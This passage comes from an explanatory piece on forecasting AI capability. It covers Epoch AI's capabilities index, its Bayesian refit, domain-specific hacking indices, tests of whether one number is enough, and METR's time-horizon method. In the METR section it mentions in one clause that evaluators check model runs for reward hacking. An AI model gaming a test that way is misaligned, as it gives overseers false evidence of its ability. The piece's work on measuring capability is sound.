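The fit starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A program then adjusts them all together to minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The researchers also added L2 regularisation, a small penalty that grows with the square of each parameter, which keeps abilities finite even for perfect scores and pulls poorly measured values towards 0.

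The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Anchoring the scale to a different benchmark changed the results very little. On this scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65.

### Placing one model

The published index, the ECI, uses the same curve but larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose that on this scale benchmark A has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.20, while benchmark B has a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.08. These slopes are realistic, since Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a suite of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a suite of unusual machine-learning tasks. A model must gain about 13 points of ability to go from 20 to 80 percent on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML.

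A new model scores 80 percent on A and 50 percent on B. Its score on A alone implies an ability of 140 + ln(0.8/0.2)/0.20 = 146.9. Its score on B alone implies 155, because a model scores 50 percent when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. No single ability produces both scores, so the fitted ability is the one with the smallest total squared error.

| Ability | Predicted score on A (%) | Predicted score on B (%) | Sum of squared errors |
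|---|---|---|---|
| 146.9 | 80.0 | 34.4 | 0.024 |
| 150.4 | 88.9 | 40.9 | 0.016 |
| 155.0 | 95.3 | 50.0 | 0.023 |

The best compromise is 150.4, which puts the model about level with GPT-5. At that level, one more point of ability would raise the predicted score on either benchmark by about 2 percentage points, so both have about the same influence. Benchmark A has a steeper slope, but the model is far enough above A's difficulty that the curve has started to flatten.

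This example treats the difficulties and slopes as known and ignores the small penalty. In the real fit, each new score can also change the benchmarks' parameters, which can change the estimated abilities of other models.

### From least squares to Bayesian fitting

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index combines 41 benchmarks. In 2026 Epoch AI replaced least squares with a Bayesian method, which starts with a broad range of plausible values for each parameter and uses the scores to narrow it. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change. The error bars in the 2025 paper showed only how far a value could move before the total error rose by 5 percent, so they could not be read as probabilities. The index now reports the mean of each model's plausible ability values, with an interval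 that has a 90 percent chance of containing the model's ability. Epoch AI can also estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another, and puts it at 72 percent for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5.

The Bayesian version also treats noise differently from least squares, which counts a miss of 9 percentage points the same everywhere on the curve. It assumes that scores vary less near 0 and 100 percent, and it estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark. If both benchmarks in the example have a noise level of 0.1, the centre of Epoch AI's starting assumption, the expected noise is about 6 percentage points for a predicted score of 89 percent and 10 points for one of 41 percent. The miss on A therefore counts for more, and the most probable ability for the same scores falls from 150.4 to 148.3.

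Epoch AI clips scores to between 0.1 and 99.9 percent, because the beta distribution it uses for the noise cannot produce exactly 0 or 1. It also requires a model to have at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, although a model that qualifies keeps all its scores. The index has no maximum, but a future model that scored above 90 percent on nearly all the benchmarks would have too few scores in that range to get a value.

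The scale fixes the scores of the two anchor models, so those scores have no uncertainty, and every interval describes a model's position relative to them. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, GPT-5.1, which is close to an anchor, has an interval 2.3 points wide. The interval for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in those data, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Its width of 6.4 points equals more than five months of progress at the current rate, and it applies to the end of the trend line that matters most for a forecast.

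### The trend at the frontier

Ho and colleagues measured progress by fitting a straight line over time to the estimated abilities of the models that ranked highest when they were released. The scale uses no release dates, so the method does not directly impose steady growth. With data from 2023 onwards, ability rose by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67).

The table compares this rate with later estimates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the index, so one unit is roughly 24 points.

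| Estimate | Units a year | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, data from 2023 | 0.55 | about 13 |
| Paper, benchmarks dropped at random | 0.54 | about 13 |
| Paper, earlier data added | 0.42 | about 10 |
| Paper, before April 2024 | 0.35 | about 8 |
| Paper, after April 2024 | 0.69 | about 16 |
| Index, before April 2024 | | about 8 |
| Index, after April 2024 | | about 15 |
| Index, models without reasoning | | 6 |
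| Index, reasoning models | | 14 |

For the second row, Ho and colleagues dropped a random share of the benchmarks and refitted the scale, repeating this 100 times. The middle 95 percent of the resulting rates ran from 0.43 to 0.64, so the trend does not depend on a few influential benchmarks. But the collection is weighted towards mathematics and reasoning, and dropping benchmarks at random does not correct that bias.

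The starting date matters more. Adding about 100 scores from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46 that barely overlaps the original one. One explanation is that progress sped up. When the researchers fitted a line with one bend, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, and the later slope was 1.95 times the earlier one. This is weak evidence on its own, because 1.95 is just short of the doubling they had set as their test for an acceleration. On simulated data with no acceleration, the test gave a false positive 38 percent of the time on average.

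Later data support the bend. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and found that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, though it warns that values from before 2023 are very uncertain. In its latest analysis, with data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI instead separates models by type and finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A threshold 30 points above today's best model is three years away at 10 points a year and just over two at 14.

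The latest trend line is fitted to 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. For mid-November 2026, it predicts a score of 168, with a 90 percent interval of about 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 174. That is about five months ahead of the line and at the upper edge of the interval. If the trend and its noise had stayed the same, about one such model in 20 would have scored higher.

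Some of that lead may come from changes to the scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gave Astra a score of 166. By 11 November its score was 169, a difference equivalent to about 11 weeks of progress. The change to Bayesian fitting moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so new benchmark results may explain much of the difference. A forecaster should therefore take all the scores from the same version of the index, refit the line, and keep a dated copy of the data.

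According to an online reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted the index for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results link the private benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public index.

### What an average leaves out

An average score doesn't show whether a benchmark has broken items, whether a model fails easy questions but solves hard ones, or how many questions were asked. The original least-squares fit gives an MMLU score and a Cybench score the same weight, although MMLU has about 16,000 questions and Cybench has 40 tasks. For a model with a 50 percent chance on every item, sampling error alone is about 0.4 percentage points on MMLU and 8 on Cybench. The Bayesian version should reduce this problem because it learns noise levels.

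The choice of what counts as one benchmark can also change the results. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the answers would be the same. If we split B in the worked example and the model scores 50 percent on each half, the least-squares estimate of its ability rises from 150.4 to 152.9, equivalent to about two months of progress.

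Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes an index of hacking ability that treats each of the four difficulty levels of AISI's hacking challenges as a separate benchmark, and treats ExploitBench, which has 41 vulnerabilities, as one. Separating the levels adds information because they differ in difficulty, but it also gives AISI's challenges more influence on the index. Refitting the index with related benchmarks merged would show how much the trend depends on how the benchmarks are grouped.

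New benchmarks cause a different problem when every model scores close to zero. All the scores then lie on the flat part of the curve, so they don't determine how far away the steep part is. Suppose a model with an ability of 160 scores 2 percent on a new benchmark. That score is equally consistent with a difficulty of 179 and a slope of 0.20, or a difficulty of 209 and a slope of 0.08. The gap between the two difficulties is equivalent to about two years of progress.

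Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A forecaster who uses such a benchmark to represent a capability threshold would then predict too late a date. The estimate should improve once some models score well above zero, but by then little time may remain before models reach the threshold.

### When developers choose the scores

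About 80 percent of the table is empty, and selective reporting can bias the estimates. If the developer in the worked example had published only the result on B, the model's estimated ability would have been 155 instead of 150.4, an apparent lead of about four months. To limit this bias, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which report scores whether they are high or low. But developers can also train models to do well on well-known benchmarks, and independent testing does not correct for that.

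Ho and colleagues looked for both effects by comparing two groups of benchmarks released since 2024. One group contained nine benchmarks on which at least one of eight major developers had published a score, and the other contained ten on which none had. If developers were optimising for the first group or reporting selectively, models should seem more able on that group than on the second.

They did, but only by 0.12 units on average, or about two and a half months of progress at the paper's rate. To see how often chance would produce such a gap, the researchers repeatedly divided the benchmarks into two groups at random. They repeated the test with different benchmarks as the anchor. Depending on the anchor, between 10% and 37% of the random divisions produced a gap at least as large (p = 0.10 to 0.37), so the difference was not statistically significant.

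The test is too small to rule out a real effect of that size. It also averages over all models, so it could miss a large effect for one developer. For example, selective reporting may partly explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro looked weaker on CAISI's suite than on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks. Google DeepMind is one of the developers whose reporting the test covers. It also funded the paper and employs two of the paper's five authors.

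### A general index and a specific danger

A forecaster concerned with hacking or biological weapons needs a scale that moves when models' abilities in those areas change. Of the paper's 38 benchmarks, only Cybench is a hacking suite, and most models in the data had low scores on it. The list includes creative writing and video comprehension, but no benchmark tests the ability to make biological weapons. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* confirms that the current general index still contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks.

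As a result, a large advance in one dangerous skill may barely raise a model's index value. Suppose a model has ten scores with equal influence on its index value, and only one measures hacking. If its hacking ability alone rises by 20 points, its index value rises by about 2, well within the uncertainty for a frontier model. Progress in mathematics can also raise the index while hacking ability stays the same.

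Epoch AI's separate hacking index, the Cyber ECI, captures information that a general scale can miss. Using about fifteen benchmarks in June 2026, Epoch AI found that the version of Claude Mythos Preview released to selected partners in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. An early version of Mythos Preview has a Cyber ECI score but no general one, so a forecaster following only the general index would have missed that version.

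The hacking index has since grown to include 34 benchmarks that are not in the general index, but it can't be used directly as a forecasting scale either. Epoch AI scales all its specialised indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they can show a sudden jump or a family of models unusually good at something, but not whether hacking ability has grown faster than general ability over several years. To estimate that rate, a forecaster has to fit a separate scale to hacking results alone, as CAISI does.

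Even a separate scale covers only the skills its benchmarks test. The benchmarks in the June version mostly measured whether a model could exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code, and it could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at discovery on a fixed budget. One route to OpenAI's "Critical" threshold requires both skills, so a trend in exploiting known flaws could reach its target while discovery remained unmeasured.

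## Checking whether one number is enough

A single index works only if a model's skills rise and fall together. Ho and colleagues concede that this is not strictly true, since one model can beat another at coding and lose to it at understanding images. A forecaster has to check whether such exceptions are small enough to ignore, especially for the skill the capability threshold concerns.

### Principal components

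The usual first check is principal component analysis (PCA). It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and standardises every column to the same average and spread. The first component is the weighted sum of columns that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If the first component explains 90 percent of the variance, one number per model reproduces most of the table.

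The first component's share of the variance is mostly another measure of how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If every pair of K benchmarks has correlation r, the first component explains (1+(K−1)r)/K of the variance, so five benchmarks correlating at 0.71 give 77 percent. Even unrelated scores produce a first component of some size, so analysts often add a parallel analysis, which keeps only the components larger than those found in random tables of the same shape.

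In 2025 Greg Burnham applied both methods to the scores behind the ECI. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it resembles an ordinary average. The second component was borderline in the parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise. The second component gave positive weight to benchmarks in which a model does office work or operates a computer, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weight to video comprehension (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A colleague recognised this as the profile of Anthropic's Claude. The five highest-scoring models on the component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

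The shares are rough because Burnham filled gaps in the table with values from the nearest neighbours, and filled-in scores tend to repeat patterns already present. The Claude pattern has lasted, though, and Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds the software advantage in most generations of Claude. The mathematics deficit may be narrowing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 score within one point of their general index values in mathematics. This specialisation probably reflects what a developer trains for, so it can change when the developer's priorities change.

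### Patterns in the residuals

A residual is the difference between a model's actual score and the score its index value predicts. If one number were enough, residuals would look like noise. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding suite SWE-bench Verified and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a suite that uses images, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

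Correlations between residuals are easy to misread. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removes the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and finds that the 10 remaining correlations average −0.24, with 7 of them negative. Because the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, removing it forces each model's residuals to sum to roughly zero, which alone pushes the average correlation to about −1/(5−1), or −0.25. The paper instead treats the negative correlations as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath general ability. The pairs that stay strongly positive are better evidence of a shared skill. MATH and GPQA Diamond, which both need long chains of reasoning, correlate at 0.59, and the arithmetic suite GSM8K and the coding suite HumanEval correlate at 0.53. Even these correlations are unstable. The MATH–GPQA correlation was 0.92 among models from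 March 2023 to March 2024 and 0.13 among those from the following six months.

### Statistical models with several abilities

Multidimensional IRT gives each model a general ability, θ₀, and several narrower ones, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The chance of solving an item is

P = σ(a(θ₀ + k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ + … − b)),

where the loadings, k, set how much each narrower ability matters for that item. Krumdick and colleagues use this form, and it predicted scores on unseen tasks better than a single ability did.

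Adding abilities to a model always improves its fit to the data it was fitted to. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that residual correlations shrink towards zero as abilities are added, so their disappearance does not prove that the added abilities are real. A fairer test is to hide some results and compare how well each version predicts them. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) hid 5 percent of the answers and found that separate abilities for science and non-science subjects predicted them better than a single ability did, by far more than chance would explain (z = 8.2). But the total gain was only 243.6 units of log-likelihood over about 704,000 answers, which makes each hidden answer about 0.035 percent more probable on average. A forecaster using MMLU could therefore ignore the second ability, even though it is detectable.

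The gain from using more than one ability can be larger across different benchmarks. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 AI models on six benchmarks and measured how reliably each statistical model ranked a right answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The statistical model with a single ability scored 0.90, and the one with a general ability plus one for each benchmark scored 0.95. The one with six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark, also scored 0.95, so on this measure the general ability added almost nothing once each benchmark had its own. In every structure tested, some items remained more closely related than the abilities could explain.

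### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI

The limits of one number are much more obvious when people are added to the table. Most people score nearly perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ordering by difficulty fits both groups. A one-ability index can include people only by leaving such puzzles out, and one 2026 attempt dropped eight benchmarks for this reason.

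The same project then built a Bayesian version of the index with four abilities and nine human groups, from the average person to committees of experts. This version included the puzzles again, and they largely defined a separate axis, labelled fluid intelligence. The other axes cover scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks carried out by agents, and older question-answering suites. The best models are above every human group on the scientific axis but still below the experts on the fluid axis, where the trend reaches domain-expert level in spring 2027.

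Those dates depend on assumptions as well as scores. Only 6 percent of the table was filled, and without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. The developers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each release in a model family probably improves on the last, with larger gains after longer gaps. The second assumption builds some steady progress into the trend, especially for new models with few scores. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs fit the scores as well as the others but placed the human groups differently, with the best models below the average person on the fluid axis.

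Sometimes there are too few scores to tell whether one number is enough. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) fitted a single ability score for each of 782 models, using 64 benchmarks, to track AI prices at constant quality. Only about 8 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs had scores. Zhu planned to look for further abilities in the residual correlations but had too few scores to do so, and left open whether capability has one dimension or several. Some results hinted at more than one dimension. The ten benchmarks linking older models to newer ones mostly ranked models alike, with a median rank correlation of 0.81, but the weakly correlated pairs all involved GSM8K and older knowledge tests. On chess puzzles, a scale fitted to individual questions had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the overall scale.

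Zhu's results also depended on more than the order of models. Removing six linking benchmarks that models might have seen in training left the order almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but changed the distances between models. As a result, when Zhu took the ability estimates at face value, the estimated yearly fall in log prices shrank from 0.89 to 0.38. Forecasts of ability also depend on those distances.

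### Why scores rise together

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) strengthened the case that a few components summarise AI ability. Ruan and colleagues ran PCA on the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80 percent of the variance, and the first three explained about 97 percent. Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. They concluded that families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into the same few abilities. Using only weaker models, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agentic tasks.

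Later work has both repeated and qualified this result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one factor explaining 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that growth patterns vary by skill and model family. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is partly a stand-in for model size. The transform also affected how dominant that factor was in Kearns's results. On raw scores, the largest factor explained 72 percent of the variance that the benchmarks shared. On log-odds, it explained 41 percent, whether or not the statistical model included size.

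A strong first factor is weak evidence of one underlying ability because newer and larger models tend to be better at everything. Suppose developers improve five unrelated skills through separate programmes of work, and release date explains 80 percent of the variance in each. Any two skills then correlate at 0.8 across models, and the first component explains 84 percent of the variance, although the skills share only a trend over time. Burnham calls this the "contingent" world, where developers must invest in each skill separately, and contrasts it with a "deep" world, where one ability underlies them all. Benchmark tables look much the same in both worlds, but forecasts differ because in the contingent world a developer that starts to invest heavily in hacking can raise that skill while the rest continue as before.

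Correlations in Epoch AI's benchmark collection fit either account. The median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates these correlations, since models released years apart rank the same way on almost any test.

### Comparing models of the same date or size

A forecaster can remove the shared trend by regressing each benchmark's scores on release date and repeating the PCA on the residuals. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* does this for its 19 models. Release date explained between 47 and 72 percent of the variance in each benchmark, which by itself would produce a first component explaining roughly 58 to 78 percent of the total variance. The first component explained 90 percent before the adjustment and 77 percent after it, so release date doesn't account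 for all of the correlation between benchmarks. But the adjustment was probably incomplete, because it fitted straight lines to raw percentages, and any shared curve left in the residuals would keep the benchmarks correlated. Fitting a curved trend to log-odds would be a stricter test.

Regressing on the logarithm of training compute works the same way, but developers have not published compute figures for many leading models. Kearns instead used the number of parameters, a measure of model size, for 19 language tasks. This reduced the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48 and shrank the largest component by a fifth.

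A forecaster can also analyse only models released within a few months of each other, but that leaves few models to work with. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the first component's share fell from 92 percent in the year from March 2023 to 64 percent after September 2024, though the later figure comes from only four models.

Correlations should fall after any of these adjustments even if there is only one ability. Suppose each score is that ability plus independent noise with a variance of 1. If ability has a variance of 9 across models from all years, scores on two benchmarks correlate at 0.9, but if it has a variance of 1 among models of the same date, they correlate at 0.5. So the fall is not evidence of several abilities. Better evidence would be residuals that still cluster by skill, or a skill-specific ability that improves predictions for models held out of the fit.

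### A jump that the general factor misses

Suppose a model's hacking ability is its general ability plus a part specific to hacking, and the capability threshold is a hacking ability of 189. General ability rises by 14 points a year, the recent pace of the ECI.

| Month | General ability | Hacking-specific part | Hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| 6 | 147 | 0 | 147 |
| 12 | 154 | 0 | 154 |
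| 18 | 161 | 0 | 161 |
| 24 | 168 | 7 | 175 |

A forecaster who extrapolates general ability from 168 would predict that models cross the threshold 18 months later, in month 42. But the newest model's hacking ability is already 175, 7 points above its general ability. If that lead persists and general ability keeps growing at the same rate, models will cross the threshold in month 36. A straight line fitted to all five hacking values gives the same date. If the lead instead keeps growing by 7 points every six months, models will cross the threshold in month 30.

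PCA would not reveal that one number is too few here. General and hacking ability correlate at 0.986 across the five models, so the first component explains 99.3 percent of the variance, yet the general trend predicts hacking ability 6 to 12 months late. Plotting the hacking-specific part against time shows the jump clearly.

The closest real case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI placed about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. AISI says it is unclear whether that model and GPT-5.5 mark a new, faster trend on AISI's hacking tasks. One or two models are too few to distinguish a single jump from a lasting change of pace, so a forecaster should give the dates each would imply.

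### Choosing a general or a domain scale

A general scale suits a threshold that depends on many skills, such as the automation of AI research. For a threshold in one domain, the forecaster should fit a separate scale if the domain has several unsaturated benchmarks that were run on enough of the same models. The forecaster should then hold back the most recent models and predict their domain scores from both the general trend and the domain trend. If the general trend predicts them better and the gap between domain and general ability has stayed flat, the general scale is the safer choice because it draws on more data. If the gap has jumped or is widening, the forecaster should take the date from the domain scale, even if its interval is wider. If domain results are too sparse for a trend, the forecaster can use the general scale but should move its date earlier by the largest lead the domain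 has shown, which is six months in the example above.

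## Measuring ability by the length of task a model can complete

A time horizon expresses a model's ability in minutes or hours of human time, whereas an ECI score such as 168 has no meaning outside the index. METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Nguyen and Fithian describe the method as item response theory tied to an outside scale, because METR bases an item's difficulty on how long it takes people.

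### Timing people and running models

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the time people take to complete each task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of two and eight hours give a human time of four hours. For 29 percent of the tasks, it had no usable timings and relied on a time given by an expert. Errors in these times can shift the horizons.

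The people METR hires have little background knowledge of the task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner. Each task must also be a single coherent piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide the problems among themselves.

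To test a model, METR gives it a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools and lets the model work in many steps. METR first tries this setup on a small development set, then runs the model about six to eight times on each task in the main suite. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. METR also looks for reward hacking and checks that the model had a large enough token budget.

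The calculation does not use the time a model takes. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for 12 hours.

### From success rates to a horizon

Barry sets out the statistical model in a March 2026 research note for METR. For each AI model, METR fits the curve

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where p is the probability of success on a task, t is the task's human time and σ is the logistic function. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is 0 and p is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In IRT terms, ln h is the model's ability and ln t is the task's difficulty, so every doubling of the horizon is an equal step in ability. β resembles discrimination, but METR estimates one value for each model instead of one for each item.

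The odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, close to METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, the odds on a one-hour task are 12^0.6, or 4.4, which is a success rate of 82 percent. On a 24-hour task the odds are 0.66, or 40 percent. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds by about 1.5.

METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To estimate uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws a random sample of families, then of tasks within those families, then of attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time.

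Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other probability of success:

horizon at p = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 80 percent, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the horizon in the example is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. The table also gives horizons for other probabilities and a steeper slope.

| Probability of success | Horizon, β = 0.6 | Horizon, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 12 hours | 12 hours |
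| 80 percent | 1.2 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 90 percent | 18 minutes | 63 minutes |
| 99 percent | 20 seconds | 4 minutes |

METR does not report a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

The choice of success probability can also reverse a ranking. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80 percent horizon of 1.2 hours, while a model with a 50 percent horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.9 has an 80 percent horizon of 1.7 hours. A forecaster should therefore never mix 50 and 80 percent horizons in one trend.

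A model with a 50 percent success rate at some task length can have very different success rates on individual tasks of that length. METR estimates GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last group, the intraclass correlation would be 0.67, and six runs of one task would give only as much information as single runs of 1.4 independent tasks. The precision of the horizon estimate therefore depends mainly on how many tasks the suite has near the horizon.

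### A suite with too few long tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks, which took people between one second and 16 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) recounts that the best models' horizon on these tasks had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. But most of the tasks that determined the horizons took people eight hours or less. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gives this as the reason for building longer tasks.

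The next version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and 66 are very short software tasks. The other five come from RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. No task takes a person more than 30 hours.

A hypothetical suite containing only one-hour and 16-hour tasks shows why the lack of long tasks matters. In this example, a model succeeds on 80 percent of the one-hour tasks. With only two task lengths, the fitted curve passes exactly through the model's success rate at each length.

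| Success rate on 16-hour tasks (%) | Slope β | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.65 | 8.5 hours |
| 50 | 0.50 | 16 hours |
| 60 | 0.35 | 50 hours |
| 70 | 0.19 | 1,250 hours |
| 80 | 0 | undefined |

If the suite has ten 16-hour tasks, solving one more of them can raise the horizon from 16 hours to 50, or from 50 hours to 1,250. Once the success rate on the longest tasks is above 50 percent, the horizon is longer than any task in the suite, and its value depends on where the curve, extended past the data, falls to 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon stays at one hour in the first four rows because the suite has tasks of that length and the model's success rate on them has not changed.

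METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had the same weakness. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 12.5 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is almost 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated task suite, and adds that the longest tasks are few and the human completion times for them are more often guessed.

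Even so, the estimate was useful for checking a forecast. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance that it would be below 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. Cotra did not take the exact figure literally, but concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

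On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. A forecaster can still use a measurement above that length as evidence that the horizon is long, but should not let its exact value determine a trend's slope. METR also warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. In the summer of 2026 the chart still had no horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so a gap in it does not mean that progress paused.

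### How the fitted curve affects the newest models

Barry's note tests how much the horizons depend on METR's statistical choices, and first describes a mistake in the fitting program. Until March 2026, the program penalized β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and the model usually solves them, so a shallower curve through those results falls to 50 percent at a longer task length. The penalty therefore made strong models' 50 percent horizons too long. It tended to make weak models' horizons too short, so the trend was also too steep. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

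Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on the shortest tasks, but models occasionally fail them. If the curve puts the chance of failure at one in 1,000, a single failure lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure on a task with even odds. The fitting program reduces that loss by making the whole curve shallower, which lengthens the 50 percent horizon.

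Barry tested this by changing the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this is strictly better performance, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The same effect appears in the invented suite if the model solves 60 percent of the 16-hour tasks. Raising its success rate on one-hour tasks from 80 to 90 percent then lowers its 50 percent horizon from 50 hours to 30. Correcting faults in short tasks can therefore lower a strong model's 50 percent horizon.

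Barry also replaced the logistic curve with about ten alternatives. One capped the chance of success at 99.5 percent, since even people slip on trivial tasks. Another used a curve with much thicker tails, so that surprising failures affect the fit less. Some minimised squared errors instead of maximising likelihood, and a few, such as a rolling average, assumed no particular curve shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent.

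The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of curve. About 15 percent of the suite is public, so models may have seen those tasks in training. When Barry used only the private tasks, most models' 50 percent horizons changed by 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from excluding the RE-Bench tasks, which are all public. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5's success rates were between 0 and 50 percent, while Opus 4.6's were between 86 and 100 percent.

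Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also seems unusually good at optimisation problems, the kind RE-Bench contains. Barry concludes that the high scores are probably genuine and that a few tasks can change a time horizon by hours.

The table converts these changes into calendar time, assuming that horizons double every four months.

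| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50 percent horizon | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the penalty on slopes | down by up to 20 percent | 1.3 months |
| Count all short tasks as passed (Opus 4.6) | down by 25 percent | 1.7 months |
| Use another success curve | down by up to 35 percent | 2.5 months |
| Use private tasks only (Opus 4.6) | down by 40 percent | 3 months |

All of these shifts are small next to the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6, and Barry considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But the shifts mostly lower the newest models' horizons and leave older ones nearly unchanged, so they lengthen the estimated doubling time. For example, if horizons grew eightfold in a year, the doubling time would be four months. If a different curve lowered only the last horizon by 35 percent, growth would be 5.2-fold and the doubling time would be about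 five months.

### One slope for every model

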